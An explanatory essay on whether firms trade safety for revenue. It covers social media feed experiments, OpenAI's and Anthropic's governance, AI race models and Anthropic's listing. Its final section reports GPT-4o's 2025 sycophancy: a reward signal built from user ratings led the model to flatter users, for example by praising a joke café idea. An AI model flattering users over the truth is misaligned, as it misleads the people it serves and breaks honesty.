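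The title of Marginal Revolution's blog post on the trial, *Is this a lot or a little?* (2025), is a fair question about the size of the effect. Few people would notice a change of two percentiles in themselves. But an average gain of 0.06 could mean that everyone improved by 0.06, or that one person in ten improved by 0.6 and the rest not at all. The second would be much more worrying. The researchers' exploratory analysis suggests that the gains were uneven, with people over 35 accounting for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect. Anyone who compares enough subgroups will find some differences by chance, so these results need confirming.

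As in Meta's abandoned Project Mercury, participants' expectations may have biased their answers. Making both groups quit for the first week, as in the 2020 trial, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The trials are decent evidence of a small average harm among adults, but not of a conflict between safety and revenue, because they compare using Facebook with not using it, and a company is unlikely to withdraw its product as a safety measure.

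### The dispute over teenagers

Much of the public argument is about teenagers, whom these trials did not study. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in depression and anxiety among teenagers since the early 2010s. Consistent with this, the rise began as smartphones spread and was steeper among girls, who tend to use social media more. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replies that most large studies find small associations or none, and that teenagers may turn to social media because they are unhappy.

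Haidt and those who agree with him have a good answer to the small effects found in experiments. If social media harms teenagers by changing how a whole school spends its time, taking one pupil off Instagram will not undo the harm, and might add to it by leaving that pupil out. A better test would take a whole group off the product, or introduce it to a whole group at once. Facebook's early expansion introduced it to whole American colleges at different dates between 2004 and 2006. Braghieri and others used those dates in a 2022 study and found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, according to the summary in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026).

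That is similar to the gain from leaving Facebook in 2018, and larger than the gain in 2020. It is evidence that social media does some harm to young adults, but weak evidence about engagement-based ranking, because Facebook did not introduce its News Feed until late 2006. Braghieri and others suggest that the harm came from students comparing themselves unfavourably with other people. College students are also older than the 13-year-olds at the centre of the dispute. Social media probably does a small amount of harm to young people on average and more serious harm to some, but the evidence does not establish that it caused most of the rise in teenage depression. In December 2025, Australia barred under-16s from holding social media accounts. The ban affects whole friendship groups at once and may give researchers a better test.

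### Do people use it more than they want to?

Users can value a service and still wish they used it less. *Digital addiction*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, describes their 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, which covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They looked for two signs of addiction: habit formation, in which using an app now makes a person use it more later, and weak self-control, in which people use an app more than they would choose in advance.

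To test for habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use, and use fell by 56 minutes a day. It stayed about 19 minutes a day lower over the three weeks after the payments stopped, whereas without habit it should have returned to normal. To test for self-control, the researchers gave other participants a tool for limiting their own future use, which people would have no reason to do if they already used the apps exactly as much as they wished. The tool cut use by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

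The 16% probably understates the problem, because people can set generous limits, and the experiment also suggested that they are only partly aware of their weak self-control. The researchers therefore used a model to estimate how much people would use the apps if temptation disappeared altogether. In a simplified version, temptation directly adds t minutes a day, and each minute of past use adds h minutes to today's. In the long run, temptation then accounts for

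t / (1 − h)

minutes a day. If t is 30 and h is 0.25, the total is 40 minutes, because habit adds ten minutes to the original 30. For someone who uses the apps for 130 minutes a day, that is 31% of their use. These inputs are invented, but 31% is also the share of social media use that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song attribute to self-control problems.

If 31% of the hours disappeared and everything else in the advertising formula stayed the same, revenue would fall by 31%. This conflict between revenue and what users want for themselves gives a company a clear reason to offer weak time limits or make good ones hard to find. It does not always involve safety, since an hour someone regrets is a loss but need not injure anyone. According to Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), a US court held Meta and Google liable in March 2026 for deliberately designing addictive platforms. The 31% is an average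 for adults during the pandemic, and weak self-control does not explain the other 69% of use.

### Quitting alone and quitting together

The median Facebook user in the 2018 experiment wanted about $100 to give up the service for four weeks. People who had gone the four weeks without it wanted less money to do so again, which suggests that some of them had overestimated how much they would miss it.

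Other people's use can also raise the amount users want to be paid to leave a platform. Bursztyn and colleagues asked college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much the students would accept, or pay, for themselves and the other students at their university to leave together. In the 2023 draft of the paper, the average TikTok user wanted $59 to leave by themselves but would pay $28 for everybody to leave. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

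If a student's position when everyone uses TikTok is valued at zero, leaving alone is worth −$59 and leaving together with everyone else is worth +$28. The student has no TikTok in either case, so the $87 difference is the cost of being off TikTok while friends are still on it. The student would rather TikTok did not exist, and only wants the $59 because everyone else is there. A conventional estimate of TikTok's value would still count that $59 as a benefit to the student.

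Students who doubted that a whole university would really quit could have given the answer that sounded best, though the researchers tied choices to real payments to discourage this. Bursztyn and colleagues still found a trap in the version they published in 2025. Such a trap protects an app from safer rivals, but it doesn't result from a decision to put revenue before safety. The same reasoning applies to luxury brands, which people may buy partly to avoid the low status of not owning them.

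### What it costs to hide toxic posts

The most direct test of the conflict between safety and engagement is to make a feed safer and see whether people use it less. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and his co-authors did this without help from any platform, by recruiting 742 people to install a browser extension that recorded what they saw on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group. It counted a post or comment as toxic if its software predicted that at least 30% of people would call it rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. Over six weeks, it hid about 7% of what the group would have seen.

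The treated group spent 9.2% less time on Facebook, or 1.3 minutes a day on the computers where the extension ran. They saw 27% fewer ads on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. Their own posts and comments were also less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, so the filter would probably do more good if everyone had it.

Zuckerberg's defence was that advertisers do not want their ads beside angry content. If a cleaner Facebook showed 27% fewer ads, it would have to charge 37% more for each one to earn as much. The researchers know of no causal evidence on how much more advertisers would pay, and the anecdotal evidence they cite is not encouraging. Many advertisers worried about their brands after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. The price of 1,000 ad views there fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 by 2024.

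Some of the lost time went to competitors. Users for whom the extension hid toxic posts spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 related websites where it hid nothing, with most of the increase on other social networks such as Reddit. A company that hides toxic posts when its competitors don't therefore loses some of its users' time to them. As with Apple's tracking prompt and China's agreement on late fines, each company should lose less if the same rule applies to all of them.

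In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments, even though clicking earned them nothing. The effect on their welfare depended on the kind of post. There were signs that people wanted more money to read hateful posts, but not profane ones, which they found more entertaining than similar posts without profanity. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026, its abstract still reported a trade-off for platforms but no longer mentioned welfare.

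This is good evidence that one safety measure reduces revenue. It helps explain why Facebook's managers resisted changes that would reduce comments and reshares. The sample was small, though, and consisted mainly of heavy desktop users recruited through Twitter ads, so 27% is a poor guide to what Meta would lose across all its users.

### What users say they want to see

Platforms can also change the order of posts, which is less blunt than hiding them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten newest from accounts that user followed. They then asked the users about both sets, in mixed order.

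The tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side. Users liked the chosen tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the political ones less, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had nevertheless found that people spent more time on the service with the algorithm. Engagement was therefore a reasonable guide to what people wanted for most tweets, but a bad one for political tweets.

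Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted would have reduced the anger, mostly by removing tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side would have remained about as common. The ranking was limited to about 20 tweets per person, and a platform with millions available might do better. Still, a feed that satisfies its users will not necessarily make politics less hostile.

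### Do safer rankings lose users?

Several teams have changed the order of people's feeds and measured the effects. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) tested newest-first feeds on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 4,965 users of X, formerly Twitter, over seven weeks in 2023.

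Other researchers designed rankings to reduce hostility. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved posts expressing partisan hatred or antidemocratic views further down people's X feeds for a week in 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week trial with 2,000 users of Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. One feed in the trial limited the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. Stray, Baker and colleagues ran the largest trial, testing five rankings on 9,386 people for six months (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026). Some rankings promoted posts that showed compassion or appealed to both parties, while others added reliable news or demoted insults.

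| Trial | Change | Effect on users or their feeds | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* | Newest posts first | Less incivility on Facebook, more untrustworthy content on both apps | Substantially less time |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Newest posts first, for people used to the algorithm | No significant change in well-being | No significant change |
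| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts moved down | Feelings towards the other party 2.1 points warmer out of 100 | No significant change in the 2024 draft |
| Northwestern University | Extreme posters limited | Less toxic content and, after the election, more enjoyment than with the engagement feed | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing |
| Stray and colleagues | Five rankings, results combined | Gap between feelings towards the two parties 1.5 points smaller out of 100 | Facebook down 0.37 minutes a day, Reddit down 0.2, X up 0.32 |

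The change tested in the 2020 election trial greatly reduced usage, but it was a poor safety measure because people saw more untrustworthy content. The rankings that researchers designed to address a particular harm reduced usage much less, though they may still have reduced it somewhat. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the published version of Piccardi's experiment, reports that people whose feeds contained less political hostility spent less time on X and gave fewer likes.

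The increase on X is the most surprising result. If X's feed already held people's attention as well as possible, an outsider's changes should not have made them stay longer. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms can still help society without hurting their business. Some harmful rankings may survive because nobody at the company has tried a better one, rather than because they earn more. Facebook seemed more likely to face a real trade-off between social benefit and profit.

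Users did not clearly prefer the safer feeds. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, people reported slightly worse experiences (by 0.038 standard deviations), mainly with the rankings that added news or challenged political stereotypes. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation without significantly worsening users' experience. Taken together, the changes did not improve well-being.

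Gauthier and colleagues also give a reason for caution about trials that switch an algorithm off. When they moved people from a newest-first feed to X's algorithm, engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations and political views became more conservative. Moving people the other way did not reverse the political effect, because users kept following the activist accounts that the algorithm had introduced them to. A short trial without the algorithm could therefore find no effect even if the algorithm had already changed people's views. Although the algorithm raised engagement, neither switch measurably affected users' well-being, including their satisfaction with life.

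Short trials may also give a wrong estimate of the cost to the company. People may need months to adjust to a new feed, and creators may start writing calmer posts if those reach more readers. The trial by Stray and colleagues lasted six months, which was probably long enough for users to do most of their adjusting. But an experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people cannot show how creators would respond if the change applied to everyone.

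### When a filter makes people feel worse

The mental health experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that hiding toxic content worsened users' mental health, contrary to what the discussion above assumes. For six weeks, an extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for some of its 664 participants. Their symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. The increase was still there six weeks later. Hiding a similar amount of harmless content from another group had no such effect, so seeing less content does not explain the result.

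The researchers' best explanation is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. People can still learn from a friend's unpleasant post what their friends are arguing about. The effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users than from celebrities or organisations, and it almost disappeared among people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion is organised by topic. One experiment with 664 people should not overturn the case for moderation, but its design was careful, and people in the treated group were no more likely than others to report that their feeds had changed.

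If the result holds up, a company that refuses to install such a filter has not necessarily put profit before its users' mental health. The researchers suggest labelling toxic posts and letting people decide whether to open them, or filtering influencers more strictly than friends. But toxic posts can also harm people who never see them. Other research links online hatred to violence against minorities and finds that reducing it can prevent hate crimes. A filter might therefore reduce the network's revenue and make its users lonelier, while protecting people who neither use the network nor advertise on it.

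## AI developers' corporate structures and models of a race, 2013 to 2026

Before they had anything to sell, some founders of AI companies expected commercial pressure to threaten safety. When Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders asked Google to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. They later sought a more independent legal structure but failed, and DeepMind is still part of a listed company. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015 so that its research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

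In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help. Shareholders would probably resist such a promise, since keeping it could cost them most of their investment.

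### OpenAI's capped profits

OpenAI soon needed more money than donors would give, so in March 2019 it created a for-profit company under the non-profit's control. It capped what investors could earn, and the non-profit would get anything above the cap. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in.

The cap on investors' returns dealt with an extreme case, in which one company builds AGI and collects a large part of the world's income. It made almost no difference to ordinary decisions, such as whether to delay a chatbot by three months for more testing, because investors far below the cap still gained from every extra dollar of profit. The more important safeguard was the non-profit's board, which controlled the company and had a duty to the mission.

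On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board, but it offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86bn. Within five days the directors agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four who had removed him left the board.

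OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive but could not keep the company together without him. Fried, a legal scholar, told Fortune (2026) that the directors had put investors at risk and "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", because the people most concerned about safety ended up leaving. That is a harsh reading, since nobody knows what the company would have done if the directors had not acted.

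The crisis is also an imperfect test of whether a board can put safety before profit, because the directors did not name an unsafe product they wanted to stop. A law firm's review for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused Altman's dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. Blocking a single release would threaten the value of employees' shares much less than losing Altman did, so a board might be able to block a release even if it could not remove a chief executive.

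In October 2025 OpenAI removed the profit caps and turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. OpenAI also committed to the attorneys general of Delaware and California that directors would consider only the mission on safety and security questions, and that the Foundation's safety committee could halt a release. On paper this is a stronger safeguard than the old board had, because the committee can stop one product without dismissing anybody. But nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, which makes either board less likely to overrule the other.

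### Anthropic's Trust

Seven OpenAI employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to found Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a company that more clearly put safety first (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). They made it a public benefit corporation but thought this status was not enough. Anthropic explains that the status gives directors "legal latitude" to weigh the public interest without making them directly accountable to the public. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance public and shareholder interests. Experts also told Ortutay (2026, *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom*) that the company had wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

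Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised on the design, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board in stages, and now choose four of its seven directors. They also choose their own successors.

The founders have separate voting power through a single share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, says this share carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. A company owned by the seven founders holds it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in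 that company for 90 days.

| Body | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's non-profit board in 2023 | Dismiss the chief executive | Staff and Microsoft could leave with him |
| OpenAI Foundation since 2025 | Replace the company's directors and, through a committee, halt a release | Shared nearly all its directors with the company at the start |
| Anthropic's Trust | Elect and remove four of seven directors | Cannot halt a release itself |
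| Anthropic's founders | Elect the other three directors and decide most shareholder votes | Cannot choose a majority of the board alone |
| Anthropic's public shareholders | Share 49.9% of the general vote | Cannot outvote the founders |

The Trust would have to act through directors, and could replace them if they ignored a danger, but that may be too slow to stop a release days away. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in the commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can also overrule the Trust if employees vote with them, and calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its four current members are the head of a health charity, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They might judge a conflict of interest well, but would probably depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

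Anthropic's employees and founders have the same kind of practical power as employees had at OpenAI, and much of their wealth is in Anthropic's shares. Each founder has about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20bn at Anthropic's public offering price, although the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Founder control protects a chief executive who wants to spend money on safety, but does not make one want to. Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of Meta's votes, so outside shareholders could not have forced him to reject private accounts for teenagers.

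### A model of the race

None of these structures can stop a competitor from going faster. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman examined that problem in *Racing to the Precipice*, which they circulated in 2013 and published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Team i has a capability cᵢ, which it cannot change, and chooses a level of safety sᵢ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of

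cᵢ − sᵢ

wins, because precautions slow it down. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. Disaster is worth 0 to everybody, and a safe win is worth 1 to the winner. A safe win by somebody else is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a team cares only about winning, and regards losing as no better than disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, both know this, and e is 1. If A chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.2. B can beat that by choosing a safety level of 0.25, which gives it a score of 0.25. B would then have a 25% chance of a safe win, which it prefers to losing, and the risk of disaster would be 75%. To prevent this, A must cut its safety level to 0.3, the size of its lead in capability. B then cannot win even by taking no precautions, because A is assumed to win ties. The result is a 70% risk of disaster,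 although both teams would like to avoid one.

Less enmity lowers the risk considerably. If e is 0.5, B gets half the value of a safe win by A. When A chooses 0.6, losing is worth 0.3 to B, and B would have to set its safety below 0.3 to win. B therefore has no reason to undercut, so A can keep its safety at 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. OpenAI's profit cap and its promise to help a rival can both be understood as attempts to reduce e, because they would share the gains from winning or make losing more acceptable.

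A third team with a capability of 0.7 would shrink A's lead to 0.1. With e back at 1, the risk would rise to 90%. The next table gives the average risk when e is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

The first column includes teams that do not know even their own capability. Suppose two such teams each choose a safety level of 0.5. If one cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by about one percentage point, which is worth 0.005. But it would also lose 0.005, because disaster would be slightly more likely in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so neither team gains by changing its safety level. When capabilities are public, teams with a narrow lead know they must give up nearly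 all their precautions, which raises the average risk.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found one important exception to the danger of adding teams. Extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than skipped precautions, because they make it more likely that the winner will be capable enough to win safely. Anthropic's founders added another competitor in the hope of making AI safer. In most versions of the model, a new competitor like this increases the risk unless it also changes how its rivals behave.

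AI developers learn a good deal about each other's capabilities from public test results, which puts them closer to the table's second column. The model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, who all need information to make a company more careful, so it does not show that developers should keep everything secret.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that one team takes the whole prize. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all earned large revenues at the same time. The assumption would be more realistic if self-improving AI let the leader pull permanently ahead. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A developer that believes this will feel much of the pressure in the model, whether or not the belief is true.

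### When rivals might cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, are more hopeful, because a race is partly a problem of expectations. They give five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety:

- high trust, meaning that each expects the others to cooperate
- shared upside, a large gain if all of them do
- low exposure, a small loss for a company that is careful while others rush
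- low advantage, a small gain from rushing while others are careful
- shared downside, a large loss if everyone rushes

Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 10 if both are careful and 3 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 9 and the careful company gets 0. If a company thinks there is a probability p that its rival will be careful, its expected payoff is 10p from being careful and 9p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 6p, from rushing. Being careful has the higher expected payoff only if p is above 75%.

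Reducing exposure, so that a company that is careful alone still gets 2, lowers the threshold to 50%. Making a race worse for both, so that each gets 1 instead of 3, has the same effect. But if a company that rushes alone gets 12 instead of 9, no amount of trust is enough, because rushing is better whatever the rival does. Better information can help if companies overestimate the gain from rushing alone, but if they have estimated it correctly, somebody has to change the payoffs with a binding agreement or a law.

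For years, none of China's delivery apps wanted to be the first to end late fines, and they eventually ended them under a joint agreement. The same reasoning appears in Anthropic's filing. Mowshowitz notes that the company will give outside evaluators access on its own but thinks the whole industry has to be involved in slowing the most advanced work. Anthropic may be describing the problem honestly, or it may be giving a convenient reason for not acting first.

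### Who pays for a safer model

Most businesses that use AI are not racing to build it. They buy access to a model and put it in a product, such as a travel agency's chatbot. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that supplies several competing firms of this kind. Accidents are things like a chatbot giving a customer unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. The firms pay for them through lost reputation or penalties. The game has four steps:

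1. The provider decides how much data to collect for safety training.
2. It bargains with each firm over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms compete for customers.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / (k + nʳ)ᵝ

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how much accidents cost, k is the amount of safety data the firm has, and n is the amount the provider has. The exponent r lies between 0 and 1 because general data is less useful than data from the firm's own business. If r is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples are as useful as 100 of the firm's. The exponent β measures how quickly accidents fall as data grows. If β is 1, doubling the useful data halves accidents.

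A safer chatbot lowers a firm's costs, which lets it sell more and take customers from its rivals. For the industry as a whole, the rivals' losses mostly offset the firm's gain, so each firm invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Suppose β is 1 and there are five firms whose services are fairly similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). If the most profitable amount of safety data for the industry is 100 per firm, the formulas imply that each firm aims for 153. Customers also benefit through lower prices, and counting that benefit raises the best amount for the whole market to 158, slightly more than the firms aim for.

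However, more competition does not always mean more safety. With only two firms in the same market, each would aim for about 185, because each sells more and has more to lose from accidents. Competition pushes firms above the industry's preferred level, but it also reduces the profits that give them a reason to invest in safety.

The provider pays for the safety data before it negotiates, so a firm need not compensate it in full. With equal bargaining power, a subscription fee and r = 0.5, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. It invests even less if it charges by use. The firms would be better off collectively if they paid the provider to do more, but they do not do so when they negotiate separately.

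As long as the firms still add data of their own, they make up this shortfall and reach 153, so the final products are no less safe. But the shortfall wastes money, because five firms each pay for work that the provider could have done once. The provider's choice directly affects final safety only when the provider does so much that the firms add nothing.

Tsoy's results depend heavily on who pays for accidents. The firms bear the cost in the main model, and an extension that makes the provider liable gives similar results. As in Shavell's work, harm to anyone else counts only if the firms pay for it. The model assumes that extra safety data never makes the product less useful, that the firms are alike, and that no firm can use AI to drive the others out of the market. Tsoy's safety investment neither reduces use, as hiding like counts did on Instagram, nor slows a developer down, as precautions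 do in the race model. The analysis excludes catastrophic risks, so it cannot show that the market will make the most dangerous models safe.

Tsoy's analysis gives a reason to regulate the provider. A moderate minimum for the provider's safety work would increase the industry's profit if the firms were also investing, by shifting that work to where it is cheapest. A minimum standard for the firms' products has no effect if it is below what they would choose anyway. Either standard can backfire if it is so strict that firms stop using the provider's model or the provider leaves the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which makes both standards look better than they would be in practice.

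### Anthropic's stock-market listing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for an initial public offering. The public version followed on 26 October, and the shares, offered at $83, began trading on 19 November. The offering raised $93.5bn and a private sale to seven technology companies raised another $26bn, according to Anthropic's closing announcement (2026). Reports of the company's value after the first day of trading ranged from $1.3tn (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*) to $1.75tn (Huamani).

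Anthropic wants the money largely for computing. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417bn of future leases for computing and infrastructure in the October filing, and Mowshowitz put all the company's computing commitments at roughly $800bn. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports total commitments of about $900bn in the final prospectus, with $70.7bn due within a year of the end of September. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8bn, or $67bn a year, so the total equals more than 13 years of revenue at that rate.

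Anthropic expects to keep about $117bn from the share sales. Mowshowitz calculates that it already had $131bn and that its operations brought in more than they spent in the first half of 2026. Its finances are therefore very different from those of the strained airlines in Rose's study. But it has promised to pay for computers that it can afford only if revenue keeps growing, and a long delay to a new model would threaten that growth. The company is therefore under pressure to avoid such a delay, whether or not shareholders hold a majority of votes.

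Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD and Broadcom all sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners, and all bought its shares in the private sale. Those shares carry no vote on general matters, but the companies' supply contracts give them other rights, including over when Anthropic can draw on some of its financing. Zinner notes that having these rights does not mean any supplier has used them to press for a decision.

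In its S-1, Anthropic tells investors that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its public purpose. It also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. The filing focuses on investors partly because the law requires companies to warn people who might buy their shares. Mowshowitz complains more specifically that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. If so, the listing has already affected what the company says, though that is not evidence that it has dropped a safety measure.

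Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company does accept such costs. In an interview on the day of the listing, he compared AI's progress to a car that could suddenly go 200 miles an hour instead of 60. He said Anthropic was choosing to drive at perhaps 90 and using the rest of the gain to build its models properly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, had accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Outsiders cannot easily check Amodei's comparison because they do not know how fast Anthropic could have developed its models.

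*Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI has put off its own listing, probably until 2027. Until then, OpenAI can raise money privately, while Anthropic will have to publish results every quarter and explain any fall in growth to shareholders who can sell the same day.

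## Chatbots built to bring users back, 2023 to 2026

Much of OpenAI's value depends on ChatGPT's continued growth. In early 2023, a few months after launching ChatGPT, the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how many people used it each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who went on to run ChatGPT, recalled that some colleagues questioned why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

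Until 2026 ChatGPT carried no ads, so an extra hour of use earned OpenAI nothing directly and added to its computing bill. Regular use could still raise revenue if it kept people subscribing. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and has a 10% chance of cancelling each month. They will stay for ten months on average and pay $200. If a friendlier chatbot halves the chance of cancelling, they will stay for 20 months on average and pay $400. If the extra conversations cost OpenAI $3 a month, it still gains $140 per subscriber before its other costs. Having more free users also helped the company raise money from investors.

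### How thumbs-up data can favour flattery

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. It can arise in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI combines several of these scores, called reward signals, which cover things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

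In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. After the update, one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". The table gives invented scores to two possible answers.

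| Answer | Main score | Thumbs score | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher overall once thumbs ratings make up more than a third of the total, even though the main score still favours the candid one. OpenAI thinks something similar happened when its changes, which also involved memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records only how someone felt on reading the answer, so it misses later results such as losing money on a café.

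Facebook's feed formula was also a weighted sum that rewarded the wrong things when its weights were wrong. But Facebook used the formula to choose among posts that people had already written, whereas a reward signal changes what the model writes.

### The release of HH

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests on some users, a version known internally as HH performed best. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees. Before a full release, the Model Behavior team, which handled ChatGPT's tone, tried HH in what the company calls a "vibe check". The team thought HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

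OpenAI released it anyway and completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained about the flattery. Late on Sunday the company changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, called GG.

The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the fault because people who give flattering answers a thumbs-up will probably also prefer them in a side-by-side comparison. The tests therefore favoured the same trait as the training had. Only the vibe check did not depend on users' approval, and OpenAI overruled it.

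In a post-mortem published a week after the release, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and admitted that its release process had no test for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The post-mortem differs from the Times account on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

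The accounts also differ on the motive for the launch. OpenAI attributed it to positive signals from the people who tried HH. It said its A/B tests measure usage patterns, among other things, but did not mention whether users came back daily. Both accounts could be accurate, since people often return to a product because they like it.

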